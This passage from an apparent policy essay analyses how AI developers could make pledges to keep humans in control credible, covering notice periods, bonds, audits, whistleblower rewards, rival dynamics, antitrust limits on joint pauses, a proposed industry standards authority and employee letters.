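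| 3% fine, free repeal | 370 | 40 | 40 |
| 3% fine, 60 days' notice before repeal | 370 | 540 | 370 |
| 3% fine, 60 days' notice, q raised to 0.6 | 640 | 540 | 540 |

The fine in the second row is 900 times the penalty in the first, but abandoning the pledge costs the same in both, because the company would delete the pledge and lose $40 million in trust. The cost exceeds the $500 million gain only in the last row. But if r2 were above $500 million, the company would not repeal the pledge even if it were free to.

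### Making repeal slow

The notice period deters repeal in this example because it is longer than the committee's review. A company that announced a repeal to avoid the 30-day approval process would have to wait 60 days, so it would lose the whole $500 million it hoped to gain, which is the burden of repeal, d.

Advance notice mainly deters a developer from abandoning its pledge for the sake of one finished model. It does much less to stop a developer that wants to drop the pledge permanently. If the developer starts ten such models a year, repeal could be worth $5 billion a year, and a two-month delay would not discourage it.

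*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes how a sincere promise can become tempting to break. A government may sincerely say that it will not build dams to protect houses on a flood plain. But once people live there, building the dams becomes the better policy, and people who foresee this build their houses anyway. Similarly, a developer may sincerely pledge to wait for its committee's decision before releasing a model, then be tempted to break the pledge when the model is finished and a rival is about to launch one.

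A supermajority rule is harder to remove. If a Delaware company's certificate requires a two-thirds vote to change a clause, shareholders need the same two-thirds vote to drop that requirement. Anthropic's founders, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, could not drop it alone. But the other shareholders also profit from speed, so the rule adds little to d if nearly all of them want the pledge gone.

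Requiring an outside body's consent is better protection because that body may have nothing to gain from the model. Its independence depends on how it is funded and who appoints its members. A safety organisation that relies on a yearly grant from the developer may be reluctant to refuse consent, so the developer would do better to fund it several years in advance and give up the power to choose its members.

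### Putting money at risk

Schelling's house buyer made a promise believable by agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for breaking it. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared such arrangements to giving hostages. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, who might otherwise find an excuse to keep it.

A developer could post a bond with an independent trustee and forfeit the money if it dropped the sample pledge. Without a large fine, the bond would have to be about $1.33 billion to deter a breach when q is 0.3, since 0.3 × $1.33 billion plus the $100 million in lost trust comes to $500 million. If auditors doubled q to 0.6, half that bond would be enough.

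Deterring repeal is cheaper, because an open repeal is public and the forfeit is certain. A bond of a little over $460 million would be enough. But the terms must make the company forfeit the bond on repeal as well as on breach, or it could cancel the pledge and get its money back.

If a developer backs its pledge with money, someone else should hold that money. American coal companies have to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, and regulators let some large ones "self-bond", which means backing the guarantee with only their own finances. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. It also matters who receives the money if the developer breaks its pledge. OpenAI would lose much less by forfeiting money to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, than to an unrelated party.

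Smaller penalties may deter executives, because they receive only part of the company's gain. If the chief executive's share of the $500 million is 1%, or $5 million, then a 30% chance of forfeiting $20 million in pay outweighs it, with an expected loss of $6 million. The board could offset the loss with a larger bonus the next year. Nasdaq already requires listed companies, now including Anthropic, to recover some bonuses after correcting their accounts. In 2024 Microsoft began tying part of its top executives' pay to security goals, but neither this policy nor the Nasdaq rule covers a promise to keep humans in control.

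A windfall clause instead reduces how much a company stands to gain. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. In their illustrative schedule, donations begin when annual profits pass 0.1% of world output, which is now more than $100 billion. Such a clause might ease a race to dominate the economy, but it would not reduce the invented developer's $500 million.

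### Finding breaches and letting someone act on them

Under the 3% fine, raising q from 0.3 to 0.6 adds $270 million to the expected cost of a breach, as much as doubling the fine would. An auditor who can read the server logs could check every model against the committee's minutes, but one who sees only documents the company selects may barely raise q.

Employees may notice a breach sooner than an auditor, but they risk their careers by reporting it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. An employee would receive at least $90 million from a $900 million fine, but at most about $300,000 from a fine just over $1 million, which may be less than their unvested shares are worth.

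A third party named in a customer's contract could seek an injunction even if the customer would rather keep using the model, but the third party would need enough money to litigate against the developer.

| Device | Who must agree | How a company could evade it | Adoption by frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The board, plus shareholders if it is in the certificate | Give notice every month in case it is needed | None known for oversight pledges; OpenAI must warn Delaware of significant governance changes |
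| Supermajority | The board and shareholders | Move the model to an affiliate that the certificate does not bind | Anthropic has described one for changing its trust, without giving figures |
| Outside consent | The company and the outside body | Pick a friendly body or squeeze its budget | OpenAI, for its terms with two attorneys general |
| Forfeited bond | The company, the holder and the recipient | Name an affiliated charity as recipient | None known |
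| Forfeited pay | The board and the executives | Make up the loss with other pay | None known for oversight pledges |
| Independent audit | The company and the auditor, or a legislature | Limit access or change auditors | Anthropic has admitted METR; the White House accord's signatories have promised auditors |
| Protected whistleblowers | The company or a legislature | Define the protected group narrowly | Anthropic by policy; California requires some protection |
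| Named third party | Both parties to the contract and the third party | Name one that cannot afford to sue | None known |

Adoption is thinnest for the devices that would take money from the company or its managers. Developers have been readier to let people look.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Skipping the committee gives the hypothetical developer a lead only if its rivals keep waiting. If they all skip it, they all run the extra risk without any of them getting ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the whole industry.

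A promise to wait for as long as rivals wait reduces the gain from cheating. Suppose the $500 million builds up evenly over 30 days, and rivals stop waiting once they learn of a breach. If they learn after 10 days, the cheater keeps about $167 million, less than the $370 million a breach costs under the 3% fine. If they learn after 30 days, the cheater keeps the full $500 million. Risk reports published every three to six months are therefore too slow to support such a promise.

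Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI development starts with verification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sorted his proposals by who has to join:

1. A single company can give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies would have to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
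3. Democratic governments would have to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them up. In the formula, an evaluator can raise q to 1, but q·s is still zero if s is zero. Embedded evaluators can quickly tell rivals about a breach, if their terms allow it, but somebody else has to impose the sanction.

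In November, Amodei announced a promise that resembles the sample pledge. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the wording, which is precise enough for an evaluator with access to the logs to check. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, nobody has to approve the model when the 14 days end, and the company adopted the wait "as an experiment", so it can stop at any time.

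Häggström objects that the wait is far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. The waits would then total 84 days.

Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. The difference roughly measures how much more Anthropic would accept under a law that also bound its rivals than it will do alone. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. That is a larger sacrifice, but Anthropic again chose it and can end it.

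The law Amodei proposes would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model enters internal use, and would let the government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It would replace a developer's promise that depends on what rivals do with a legal duty on the developer and its rivals, at least within one country.

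### When an agreement to wait breaks competition law

Companies that agree to wait for one another may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds automatically ("per se"), including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could condemn a joint pause per se.

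Felstead tests this on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and the other developers are notified, so that they pause work on similar models too. Work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Version | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
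|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, with a risk of automatic condemnation |

The features that would make a joint pause credible, such as verification and consequences for defecting, are also evidence of an agreement under antitrust law. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards an agreement meant to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would still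 risk years of litigation and triple damages. The Associated Press reported in September that subscribers had already sued four developers over an alleged slowdown agreement.

The sample pledge would probably be easier to defend than a pause. If several developers agreed to have their own approval committees, they would be adopting a safety procedure, and each could still approve its models as fast as it liked. The risk would grow if they also agreed on a minimum wait or let one company block a rival's model.

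Developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since a cartel could use the same exemption to raise prices. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

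A statute would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Companies can lobby together for such a law, since the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint petitions to the government.

### The proposed standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which could settle who counts as an auditor, a question the White House accord leaves open. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

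Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but its power comes from public law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot resign and keep trading. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and the SEC supervises FINRA.

The AI companies' version would have no government oversight, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers have not been specified. If a member can leave freely, d stays close to zero and the body's rules are no more binding than a safety framework. Some rivals may never join. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and a promise that depends on all major developers fails if Meta stays out.

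Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. Developers could still have legal duties under such a system. Members of an independent standards body could sign contracts that require a year's notice to leave and a bond that they lose if they quit early. Large customers could also refuse to buy from uncertified developers, though an agreement among rivals to exclude others would bring back the antitrust risk.

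The plan has another gap when applied to the sample pledge. Standards for testing before release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, unless the authority chose to extend them.

### What staff and customers can do

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures. The letter asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to deliberately slow automated AI research.

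Employee support for the open letter was broad but varied by company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In a copy of the list from the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous. Some anonymous signers may have feared trouble at work, although Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed by name and both companies endorsed the letter.

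The letter is weaker evidence of staff pressure than the number of signatures suggests. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now and that none of them threatened to resign. The letter also says that competition discourages any company from slowing alone, which a manager could quote to defend dropping a unilateral pledge. The letter would be more of an obstacle to a company that broke an industry-wide rule, because its own staff had asked for the means to create such a rule.

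Resignations could cost a developer a lot if enough people left. If replacing a senior researcher and making up the lost work costs $5 million, an illustrative figure, then 100 departures would cancel the invented developer's $500 million gain. Far fewer people have actually resigned over the risks. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) mentions two, both from major developers. One was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left days before Amodei's September essay, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). His resignation may not have prompted the essay, because the companies were already discussing a standards body before it appeared, as The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported.

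Employees can also use their power against the people meant to restrain the company, as OpenAI staff did in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless the company reinstated its fired chief executive.

Amodei thinks recruits matter more than people realise. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has seen this first-hand, but he has a stake in people believing it and offers no figures. The effect should be strongest for practices that recruits can see and compare, so it should be stronger for published committee decisions than for private ones.

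Investors may object less to restraint than managers fear. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

### Letting a pledge change slowly and in public

A pledge that is hard to abandon is also hard to correct. Anthropic says it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models found many of them. If attackers were already exploiting one of those flaws, a rule that kept the best model switched off for a month could do more harm than good. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this problem by exempting safety and security work.

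Binding only the careful companies could also make matters worse, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause. A developer that had posted a billion-dollar bond might have to let a less careful rival overtake it, and a developer that foresaw this might never post the bond.

These are good reasons to let a company change its pledge, but they do not require letting it do so alone or overnight. FINRA's rules change regularly, yet most changes need the SEC's approval after a period for public comment. A developer could draft the sample pledge along similar lines:

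> The company will not deploy a model internally until a named human committee approves it. The company may weaken this rule only with the consent of an independent body and 60 days after publishing its reasons. The change will apply only to models whose training begins after that.

The last condition matters most when a developer is under pressure. The developer could not exempt a finished model by changing the rule, however good its argument, so it would gain nothing from a hasty repeal. It could still fix a bad rule for later models. It could also strengthen the pledge immediately and without notice, but the independent body would decide whether a disputed change strengthened or weakened it.

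Emergencies need a separate exception, or managers will stretch the ordinary rule to cover them. The company could, for example, use an unapproved model for up to seven days to repair a security flaw if it told the independent body the same day and published the decision within a week. Only the committee could extend the exception.

A developer could also be released from its pledge if a careless rival posed a threat. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind already allow for this, but each company judges for itself whether the condition is met. A firmer version would require the developer to show the independent body that a rival was using a comparable model without similar checks. The body could then shorten the committee's review instead of abolishing it, and restore the full review once the rival adopted one.

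A fixed term would make such a pledge easier to accept. A developer might refuse to bind itself forever but agree to three years, with the bond returned at the end if it had kept the pledge. The term should not end just as the company expects to finish an important model, so the decision on renewal would have to come at least a year before the pledge expires.
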